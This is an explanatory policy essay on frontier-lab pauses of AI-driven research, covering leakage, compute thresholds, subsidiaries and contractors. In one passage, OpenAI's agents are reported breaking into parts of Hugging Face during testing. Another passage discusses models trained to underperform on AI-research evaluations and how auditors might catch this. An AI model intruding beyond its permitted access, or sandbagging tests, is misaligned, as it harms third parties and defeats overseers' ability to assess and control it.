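# Could AI-driven AI research continue outside a pause that binds only frontier labs?

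## What would a pause on frontier labs stop, and what would it leave running?

AI-driven research is AI research in which AI systems do much of the work of proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and reading the results. The frontier labs, the few companies that train the most capable models, now do a large and growing share of their research this way. This research produces better models, which then speed up further research. Many people in the field, including executives of the labs, worry that this cycle could produce new systems faster than anyone can learn to understand or control them. Some of them want to slow the cycle, and a few want to pause it.

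Most of these proposals would bind only frontier labs. A frontier-only pause is a binding halt on AI-driven research that applies only to those labs. It would leave startups, universities, companies in other countries and hobbyists with rented chips free to continue their AI research. How much that matters depends on how much of the AI-driven research these unpaused developers could do, and on how much more of it they would do because the labs had stopped.

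### The acceleration loop

Suppose a lab wants its next model to learn more from the same amount of computing power. Researchers propose a change to the training recipe, write the code and a test of whether the change helps, and train a small trial model with it. Depending on the result, they drop the idea or try it again at a larger scale. If the idea survives, it goes into the training run of the lab's main model. In AI-driven research, most of these steps are done by AI agents, which are models that use software tools and work for long stretches on their own. Once the main model is ready, it takes over as the agent, so the next round begins with a better agent. This cycle is the acceleration loop. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, describes much the same chain of steps, in which a failure at any one step can hold up the whole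 process.

The loop needs four inputs: research agents, research compute, data and know-how. Research compute is the computing power used for experiments, trial training runs and running the agents themselves. Data today includes practice tasks with checkable answers as well as text. Some of the know-how is in published papers, and some is only in the labs' private code and in the heads of their staff. A frontier-only pause would stop the labs from combining these inputs, but the inputs would still exist, and unpaused developers already hold some of each.

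The slowest step limits the speed of the research loop. By Amdahl's law, if AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). If AI does 90% of the work ten times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of about 5.3. Even if that 90% took no time, the factor could not exceed 10, because people would still do the last tenth at their old speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to the labs and cites a finding by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that around 80% of the time in Claude's working sessions is spent waiting for a human. That gives the labs a strong reason to automate whatever people still do. An outside group with few chips would probably be limited first by the time its agents spent waiting for experiments to finish.

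### How far the labs have automated it

Writing code is the most automated step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By November the share had passed 90%, according to Pistillo and colleagues. Anthropic's engineers were also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it counts lines of code rather than measuring their value.

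Agents are also good at running experiments towards a goal that someone else sets. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without breaking it. Its model achieved a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4×.

Choosing what to do next still depends more on people. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by phase of research and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of it. Anthropic tested models' judgement by asking what they would have done at 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Its best model beat the human's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Because Anthropic selected moments when the human had done badly, the improvement is more informative than either score.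 Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from under 1% in February, while people still set the broader direction and make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

The amount of agent labour at OpenAI has grown quickly. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than people did. By mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for each human workday, and Pistillo and colleagues put the November figure at 5.7. The quality of their work is uneven. According to OpenAI's November figures, as reported by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

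None of these numbers measures how much faster the models themselves improve. The best attempt to measure this is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had 11 weeks of unusual access to the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other labs' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A doubling is a fair central guess for what AI now contributes at one leading lab, though the true figure could be well above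 or below that. A pause on AI-driven research would remove roughly that much speedup there if people continued the work by hand.

### The proposals and whom they bind

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) has the broadest support. In it, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to back an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The statement imposes no rules on anyone, but its signatories want the option to slow down later. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, chief executive of Safe Superintelligence, commented that this works only if it is done internationally.

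Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a more definite proposal in two essays. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) set out three steps, each with a wider reach than the last. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

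*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sketches a law for frontier AI with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a mandatory waiting period before a newly trained model may be used to improve later models. Amodei suggests perhaps 60 to 90 days for a model much stronger than its predecessors.

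Amodei proposes pacing and opposes a general pause. His September essay says that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, and his November essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also asks that a federal law be a floor that states can build on, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a largely critical commentary. A state could then, in principle, regulate developers below the federal thresholds.

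The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, comes closest to proposing an actual pause. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier* offers the US government four options, all of them aimed at frontier companies under US jurisdiction:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on inference (running models they have already trained) for outside customers, and leave the rest idle.
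2. Minimum shares of computing power: for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results the company must publish. That leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. A waiting period much longer than Amodei's. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
4. A ceiling on risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company. The group's example is a chance of existential catastrophe below 1% a month.

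AI Futures regards the first option as a stopgap until one of the others is ready, and advises picking either the second or the third. Only the first resembles a frontier-only pause, and much of the work inside the labs could continue even under that option. The group warns that companies could generate training data for later use and human engineers could keep making inference cheaper.

Two of the options could also help people outside the pause. If labs must devote their chips to outside customers, some of those customers may use their increased access to strong agents for their own AI research. AI Futures would address part of this danger by forbidding labs to buy AI-generated data from outside firms, so that they cannot send their research out and take the results back in. That rule would not stop customers from doing research and keeping the results. Compulsory publication could also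 help outsiders. It discourages labs from disguising capabilities research as safety research, because competitors could use whatever they published, but competitors outside the pause could do so immediately.

OpenAI has suggested another approach, in which labs would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first and largest stage of its training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this proposal and gives Anthropic's response. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough, but the promise would cover only the labs that made it. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. An outsider could therefore improve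 an existing model by reinforcement learning alone without changing its pretraining loss.

### The voluntary delays of 2026

No government has yet imposed a pause, so the nearest real cases are two that companies imposed on themselves. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. In August, OpenAI found early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that threshold, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller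 training runs continued.

Anthropic had argued days earlier that its safeguards made such a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said of the two companies, "But neither is stopping". In November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued.

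Both delays were short and partial, and neither company gave up its chips or staff, so an outside developer would have had little time to respond and few new resources to use. The two cases show that a lab can hold back a large training run for some weeks, but they can't show what outsiders would do during a year-long pause.

### Displacement and the leakage rate

Two kinds of AI-driven research would continue outside a pause that binds only frontier labs. Baseline outside research is what unpaused developers would have done even without a pause, such as a university group's already planned project to have an agent tune training recipes. Displacement is the additional research that happens outside the pause because of it, such as the work of a startup that hires engineers who left a paused lab and rents chips the lab no longer needs.

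A pause that binds only frontier labs could push some research elsewhere, just as some production moves when one group of countries limits its carbon emissions. Economists call this carbon leakage and measure it as the rise in emissions outside the group divided by the cut inside it. The leakage rate of a pause can be defined the same way, as the increase in research outside the pause divided by the reduction inside it.

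Suppose frontier labs do 100 units of AI-driven research a year and a pause stops all of it. Outsiders, who were already doing 15 units a year, add another 8, bringing their total to 23.

| Units of AI-driven research a year | Without the pause | With the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | 100 | 0 |
| Baseline outside research | 15 | 15 |
| Displacement | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 115 | 23 |

The leakage rate is only 8% (8 divided by 100), but 23 units of research still happen, and 15 of them, nearly two thirds, have nothing to do with leakage. A government that stopped every engineer and chip from moving would remove at most 8 units. It could stop the other 15 only by extending the pause to the people doing them.

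The example also assumes that outside research would stay constant without the pause, when in reality it would grow. Suppose it was going to double over the year anyway, from 15 units to 30, and displacement raises it to 38. Someone who compared only the two years would attribute all 23 added units to the pause and report a leakage rate of 23%, when the true rate is still 8%. Measuring displacement properly requires an estimate of what outsiders would have done without the pause, which nobody can observe.

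Branger and Quirion (2014) pooled 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies in a meta-analysis. Leakage typically fell between 5% and 25%, with a mean of 14%. When the models included a charge on the carbon in imports, the range was −5% to 15% and the mean was 6%. These figures come from economic models, and there is no reason to expect research to leak at the same rate as steel or cement production. They do show that leakage can be well above zero and still leave most of a policy's effect intact, and that it can even be negative.

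The comparison with carbon is imperfect because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, while a unit of research can be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Eight units spent rediscovering what the labs already knew would not advance the best models, though they might bring weaker developers closer to them. But the leakage rate could understate the importance of eight units that led to a much cheaper, published method for training models.

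One measurement of something like leakage comes from inside a single lab. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to its most secure research environments. OpenAI reports that over the following week, in the training workloads it analysed, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase offset about 85% of the decrease, which is the leakage rate for computing power in the terms used here. (The other models must have started with roughly three times Astra's allocation.) This is a poor forecast for an industry-wide pause, because the same researchers kept the same chips and only had to pick another model to work on, whereas an outsider would first have to obtain both researchers and chips. It does show that restricting one kind of work while leaving the resources in place may mostly shift those resources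 to other work.

A frontier-only pause would also leave resources in place that unpaused developers could use. Most simply, smaller firms and universities could do more with what they already have by using open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify. Investors who had been backing the labs might fund this work. A paused lab could also shift work to a subsidiary or contractor that the rule did not cover, and its researchers could resign and continue elsewhere. Chips that the lab stopped renting would become cheaper for everyone else.

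The last route is research abroad, which a pause could either speed up or slow down. Foreign rivals might work faster to take advantage of the pause. But some of them rely on distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and AI Futures argues that Chinese companies would have less to distil, and less to steal, if the American labs stopped advancing. If that effect were strong enough, research abroad would shrink during a pause and this part of the leakage would be negative.

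## Which domestic developers and researchers would fall outside the pause?

Which US developers and researchers would fall outside the pause depends on how lawmakers define a frontier lab. No statute yet defines the term for a pause. However, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that single out developers of the most capable models, mainly requiring them to publish safety plans and report incidents. A pause would probably borrow these laws' definitions, because legislators have already debated them and companies know whether they are covered.

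### Ways to draw the line

Most of these rules start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into making a model. For a language model it is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer can work this out before training begins, so a rule based on it can apply before the model exists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, calls training compute relatively easy to measure but an imperfect proxy for risk, since more computing power does not always make a model more dangerous.

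Revenue and spending tests don't measure the model itself, but they exempt small firms. The two tests cover different companies. A lab that has raised several billion dollars but sells nothing has no revenue, however many chips it runs, so only a spending test would cover it.

A third approach is to measure what the model can do. The Forum considers capability a better proxy for risk than computing power. AI Futures suggests a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private tests to make it harder to game. A company might still train its model to underperform when tested on AI research. AI Futures expects auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the model on such tasks and seeing whether its score jumps. That is plausible at a few companies with resident auditors, but nobody would run those tests on an unreleased model at a start-up the regulator didn't know about.

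The government could also name the companies. A list leaves no doubt about who is bound, but it goes out of date as soon as a new company catches up. The European Union combines a list with a compute threshold that covers most of the relevant models, and the European Commission can designate others individually.

### The figures in current law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a general-purpose model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the law's requirements fall on large frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and then amended to follow California's approach, uses the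 same two thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, regardless of the developer's size.

| Rule | Training operations | Size of company |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue |
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ | No test |
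| Anthropic's 2026 proposal | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development |

These numbers can change. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU figure without a new act. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies designing their own risk management and disclosing the evidence for public bodies to check. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) already goes further, announcing next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

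### The dispute over 10²⁵ operations

The last row of the table comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal law published in June. It would cover only developers that meet both the training and size conditions. Anthropic has changed its view on size. A year earlier, its paper *The need for transparency in frontier AI* gave revenue of about $100 million as an example of a possible cutoff.

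By October, a bill that Anthropic had drafted was circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei's second essay. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models now take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, and that compliance costs would burden small developers more than the rich labs they compete with.

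A rule that relied only on a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations would reach well below the frontier, because that much computing costs roughly $14 million, which plenty of start-ups can raise. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, and the estimate assumes a rental price of $2 an hour. At the same rate, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million and 10²⁷ about $1.4 billion. Newer chips do the same work for less.

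Most of the objection fails because of the second condition in Anthropic's framework. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $200 million research budget would be exempt even if it trained a model with 10²⁶ operations. If the bill keeps both conditions, "most of Silicon Valley" is a large exaggeration. The "eventually" part of the objection is more plausible, because more companies will earn $500 million from AI as the business grows, and by then a threshold of 10²⁵ operations will exclude almost none of them. The framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, so regulators could raise the thresholds but wouldn't have to.

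Sacks was objecting to safety duties. A pause would be harder on a company it wrongly covered than a reporting rule would, because the company would have to stop its research rather than just write reports. That is a good reason to set a higher threshold for a pause. But raising it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ would exempt every developer in between, and those developers are the best placed to carry on the labs' work.

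### Amodei's exemption for challengers

In an exchange on X with the investor Gavin Baker, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would moderate the speed of the very best models and not constrain companies that are catching up. Amodei acknowledged that this would hurt the frontier labs' business and help their challengers, including those that release open-weight models, and offered this effect as evidence that regulation need not concentrate power. Amodei cited SB 53 as a precedent that completely exempts companies below $500 million. This slightly overstates the exemption, because smaller frontier developers in California must still publish a report on each new model and disclose serious incidents.

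The exemption has a sound safety argument behind it, because a challenger that reaches a level the labs passed a year ago adds less new danger than a lab that advances the frontier. But if the labs stand still, challengers get closer every month, and eventually one of them reaches the frontier with no rule to slow it down. AI Futures compares domestic with international pacing and argues that domestic rules do not control what trailing developers can do, so it is hard to know how much risk reduction to aim for. That argument concerns foreign rivals, but an exemption at home would create the same uncertainty.

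Who stays exempt therefore depends on whether Congress defines the exemption by company or by distance from the frontier. If Congress exempted companies by name or revenue, a successful challenger could overtake the paused labs and stay free until Congress or a regulator acted. A ceiling on capability would bind the challenger as soon as its model reached it. Amodei seems to favour a capability ceiling. The post supports government testing of open-weight models as they near the frontier, and Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026), a newsletter account of the November essay, reports that Amodei now prefers capability thresholds to limits on the computing power used for capabilities research. Under such a threshold, a qualified agency would block models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

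Anthropic's formal proposal is less clear on this point. It applies to developers above a fixed size and mentions a capability threshold only as something that may make sense later.

### Who would be left

We can see the gaps by checking whether two possible pauses would cover some invented but realistic developers. One pause uses California's definition of a large frontier developer, and the other uses Anthropic's definition of a covered developer.

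| Developer | California's definition | Anthropic's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up that fine-tunes open-weight models and spends $20 million a year | Free | Free |
| Mid-sized lab with a model at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $300 million revenue and $800 million research spending | Free | Free |
| Well-funded lab with a model at 3 × 10²⁶ operations, no revenue and $2 billion research spending | Free | Paused |
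| Chip or cloud company with a model at 2 × 10²⁵ operations and billions in AI revenue | Free | Paused |
| University group, small non-profit or individual | Free | Free |

Start-ups are the most common type of company outside the pause, and the pause would barely affect many of them. These start-ups adapt other people's models for their own products, and only some of that work counts as AI research. A few start-ups aim to automate AI research, and they could use the pause to raise money and hire.

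The mid-sized lab in the second row matters more. It has trained its own model at three times California's compute threshold, so it already has the staff, code and data pipelines that a start-up would need to build. It falls outside both definitions. The lab in the third row is in an even stronger position, and California's revenue test does not cover it.

Any threshold based on company size would cover the big chip and cloud companies, but one based on training compute might not. In 2024 Nvidia released Nemotron-4, a model with 340 billion parameters that it had trained on 9 trillion tokens, using about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Judged on that model alone, the world's leading AI chipmaker would fall outside a pause set at 10²⁶ operations. Such a company could avoid the pause by keeping each training run below the threshold, and could still give its researchers thousands of chips for experiments.

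Universities would almost certainly fall outside the pause. The EU AI Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 exempted academic research at accredited universities. Universities have little computing power, but they publish their research and train many of the people the labs hire. Some non-profits contribute more. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 2, a 32-billion-parameter model that took about 10²⁴ operations to train, along with its training data and code, so that anyone could repeat or modify the work. Individuals with a few rented chips fall below every threshold discussed here, and no regulator could audit them all.

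The developers outside the pause may include thousands of academic teams and small companies, but perhaps only a few dozen organisations have the money and experience to attempt what a frontier lab does. Those few are also the easiest to add to a rule. Whether the pause covered the labs' own affiliates and contractors would depend on how the rule defined control of a company.

### Training thresholds and research with existing models

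Any pause that uses a training threshold has a more basic problem. The threshold is based on how large a model someone trains, but the pause is meant to cover the use of models to do AI research, which doesn't require training a large model.

If a small team downloaded an open-weight model and ran it as a research agent, none of the operations used to run it would count under the laws, which count training but not inference. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model from December 2024, uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so a billion tokens of agent work would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. The team could process about 135 trillion tokens before using 10²⁵ operations.

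The experiments would also stay far below the compute thresholds. A trial run that trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about three and a half days on one H100. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take more than 80,000 such runs, and even then they would not legally count together, because the thresholds apply to each model separately.

Important ideas have come from experiments of about this size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how much computation went into developing methods that frontier models now use. The Transformer, the design underlying nearly all of today's language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in 2017, 2.5 million times less than California's threshold. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's main calculations, took about 6 × 10²⁰. Even if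 developing the Transformer had also involved a thousand failed ideas that each took as much computation, the total would be about 4 × 10²², 250 times below the European threshold.

A few ideas need a lot of hardware for a short time. Developing ZeRO, a method for spreading the training of a large model over many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware roughly 600 times as fast as the Transformer's. A limit on the number of chips in use at once could have stopped its developers, but a limit on total operations would not have.

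Improving a downloaded model is mostly unrestricted as well. California treats a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used the threshold amount of computing power, so a firm that added 10²³ operations of reinforcement learning to someone else's 10²⁶-operation model would not qualify. The European Commission's guidelines are a little stricter and treat a company as the provider of a modified model once it has added more than a third of the original training compute. A company could still add about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to a 10²⁵-operation model before crossing that threshold.

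A training threshold is still somewhat useful during a pause. Each turn of the acceleration loop has to produce a better model, and an outside group building a new leading model from scratch would probably need more than 10²⁶ operations. A pause that applied to anyone crossing that threshold would stop the group. It would do little about improvements to existing models, and nothing about ideas that someone publishes or saves until the pause ends. It would also fail if it exempted small companies, because they could then cross the threshold freely.

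The obvious alternative is to regulate the research itself, as AI Futures' waiting period does. The group also mentions a stricter version in which companies could use no AI at all for AI research. Auditors would have to decide whether what a model was doing helped with AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen show how much work that would take. Each company would log how it uses all of its computing power, sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to verify. In their example, pacing cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's computing power to 20%.

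Dean and Larsen deliberately define capabilities research broadly, to include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer: experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training, and running models in support of any of these. They admit that they can't define it crisply, but that may not matter much inside a large company with auditors on site. Applied to everyone, the definition would cover a doctoral student testing an optimiser and a hospital cleaning up data for its own chatbot. Lawmakers would need to exempt small users, which would bring back the gap that the activity rule was meant to close. The proposed disclosures would also start with a narrow group of companies, since Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish them in the safety frameworks they already produce under SB 53.

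Companies that host models can impose some limits of their own. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic has restricted the use of Claude Fable 5 for frontier AI development. Such a restriction works only when the model runs on the company's servers, so it does not affect a model that someone has already downloaded.

### How a fixed threshold wears out

Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, keeps rising, so a model below a fixed compute threshold can do things that once required a model far above it.

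Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its model. DeepSeek used about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as many, and its model scored higher on most standard benchmarks. The European threshold lies between the two, so the presumption of systemic risk applied only to the weaker model. This pair exaggerates the general trend, because Meta chose a design that runs every parameter for every token, which was already known to require more computation, but it shows that a compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one.

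Suppose efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year. A model trained with *L* operations after *t* years will then perform like one trained with *L* × *g*ᵗ operations today. The time until a model just under the threshold *L* can match today's best, trained with *F* operations, is

*t* = ln(*F* / *L*) / ln *g*

If *F* is 10²⁷ and efficiency triples every year, a rate close to the usual pre-2025 estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ lasts about 2.1 years and one of 10²⁵ about 4.2 years. If AI-driven research raised the yearly factor to ten, the thresholds would last one and two years, respectively. These estimates are for training from scratch, and distillation from a stronger model could shorten them.

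Cheaper chips also let ordinary companies with unremarkable models cross the computing-power threshold. The rule could therefore catch too many developers, as Sacks worries, while still missing dangerous ones. Anthropic concedes that the computing power needed to train dangerous models may fall, but lowering the threshold to match would cover still more small developers.

This erosion would hardly matter during a pause of a few months unless efficiency rose very fast, but over two or three years it could determine whether the rule still worked. Unpaused developers would add to it, because much of their research would be about getting more capability from fewer chips.

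## Could a paused company continue through subsidiaries, contractors or departing staff?

Even a pause that covers the right labs could miss work by their subsidiaries, contractors and former employees. A company is responsible for a subsidiary it controls, but rarely for an independent supplier, and it has little control over people who have resigned. However, departing staff could take only what they know, whereas a subsidiary could use everything the lab owns.

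### Subsidiaries and control

US law can bind a foreign subsidiary directly, or it can hold the American parent responsible for it. The sanctions on Cuba bind the subsidiary directly. Their definition of a *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* (eCFR) includes any company in the world that US citizens, US residents or US companies own or control. A French firm with an American owner can therefore break US law by trading with Cuba.

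Under the Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024), which restrict American investment in Chinese technology, a US company must take "all reasonable steps" to stop a foreign company it controls from making an investment that the rules forbid to Americans. If the subsidiary invests anyway, Treasury considers whether the parent had signed compliance agreements with it, used its shareholder rights, trained staff and audited its own controls. A parent that had done all this might escape a penalty even though the investment went ahead. This gap would matter more in a pause on AI research, because nobody could undo the results of a subsidiary's experiment the way Treasury can order a company to sell an investment.

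Control here means holding more than 50% of the votes in a company or on its board. Suppose a US lab owns 60% of a foreign holding company, which owns 60% of a research company. Because the lab controls the holding company, the rules credit it with the full 60% of the research company rather than 36% (60% of 60%), so the research company counts as controlled. If the lab owned only 50% of the holding company, and the holding company owned 80% of the research company, the lab would be credited with 40% (50% of 80%), and the research company would not count as controlled.

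A test based on votes can miss a company that depends on a lab for its chips, code and managers. Another federal definition, reproduced in OpenJurist's *15 USC 8101*, covers any foreign affiliate "controlled in fact" by an American business. That definition would suit a pause better, although regulators and courts would have to decide case by case what counts as control.

| Rule | Test for attributing one company to another |
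|---|---|
| Cuba sanctions | US persons own or control it |
| Outbound-investment rules | A US parent holds more than 50% of the votes |
| Definition in 15 USC 8101 | A US business controls it in fact |
| Export-control Affiliates Rule | Blacklisted parties own 50% or more |
| November 2026 chip rule | Location of the ultimate parent's headquarters |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the table's Affiliates Rule in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. A government could trade away a pause's affiliate provisions in the same way.

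The chip rule is more lenient towards American-owned buyers. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Brazil and three other countries, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exclusion for qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. This exclusion makes sense if the aim is to keep chips from China. A pause would need to be stricter with American-owned buyers, because an overseas subsidiary is one of the first places an American lab could move its research.

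California counts affiliates' revenue to help decide which companies are big enough to cover. A pause that did the same would still need a separate clause to stop affiliates from doing research.

A pause would also need a way to find out what subsidiaries were doing. The Treasury Department expected about 318 notifications a year under its outbound investment rules. Its proposal to revise them, *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), reports that Treasury received about 100 in 21 months, or 57 a year. There may have been fewer deals than Treasury expected, or some investors may not have reported theirs.

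WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that Treasury's current outbound investment rules ban some AI investments and require notice of others, depending on the system's purpose and training compute. The proposal would ban investment in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. A pause could similarly cover every company a lab controls, whatever the size of its models.

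### Google DeepMind between two governments

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its California research group, in 2023. Google DeepMind is still based in London, but it belongs to Alphabet, Google's American parent, and depends on Alphabet's money and chips. Britain can regulate companies registered there and the work people do in London. The United States can regulate Alphabet and, through it, the London subsidiary. It could also bind American citizens who work in London, since the investment rules define a "U.S. person" to include citizens and permanent residents as well as the foreign branches of US companies.

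If the United States alone imposed a pause, and its law covered foreign companies controlled by American ones, most of the frontier work in London would probably stop. Alphabet decides what its London researchers may run on its chips, and keeping that one research group going would risk penalties on its whole American business. A US law that covered only work on American soil would be far less effective, because the projects could continue in London with the same resources.

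If Britain alone imposed a pause, Alphabet could move its London lab's work to its teams in California. The handover would take some time, and some London researchers would refuse to move, but the company would keep its chips, code and data. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra, computing power moved to the company's other models within a week. The American government's decision therefore matters more than the British one, even for a lab headquartered in London.

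Britain could still obstruct an American pause. In 1982 the Reagan administration banned foreign subsidiaries and licensees of US companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered companies on their soil to deliver it anyway, and the United States lifted the ban within months. Britain acted under the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets ministers forbid companies to comply with foreign laws that damage British trade. If ministers used it to keep DeepMind working, Alphabet would face contradictory orders. But the pipeline suppliers already had equipment to ship, whereas DeepMind would need continued access to Alphabet's computing power. Much of that is in the United States, so a British order could not easily secure it.

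### Contractors and bought-in data

Independent firms are harder to regulate because labs already pay them for many ordinary things, including software, practice tasks and expert-written answers.

AI Futures worries that a lab under limits on its own computing power would pay an outside firm to do part of its model-building. The firm could run a model on thousands of practice tasks, grade the attempts and send back the best as training data. The lab would use none of its restricted computing power to produce that data. Labs could also get similar training data from logs of what their models did for customers.

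Besides a ban on buying AI-generated data, AI Futures proposes that labs agree not to train on customer data or anything else they retain from serving customers. Auditors with extensive access would check that the computing power a lab reported as serving customers was used for that. The group thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer auditors.

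Dean and Larsen's proposed form for a lab's regular compute disclosures has a separate entry for customer usage that later feeds into training, including text that the lab paraphrases first. In their example, 19% of a lab's computing power serves customers, and a small part of that also produces training material.

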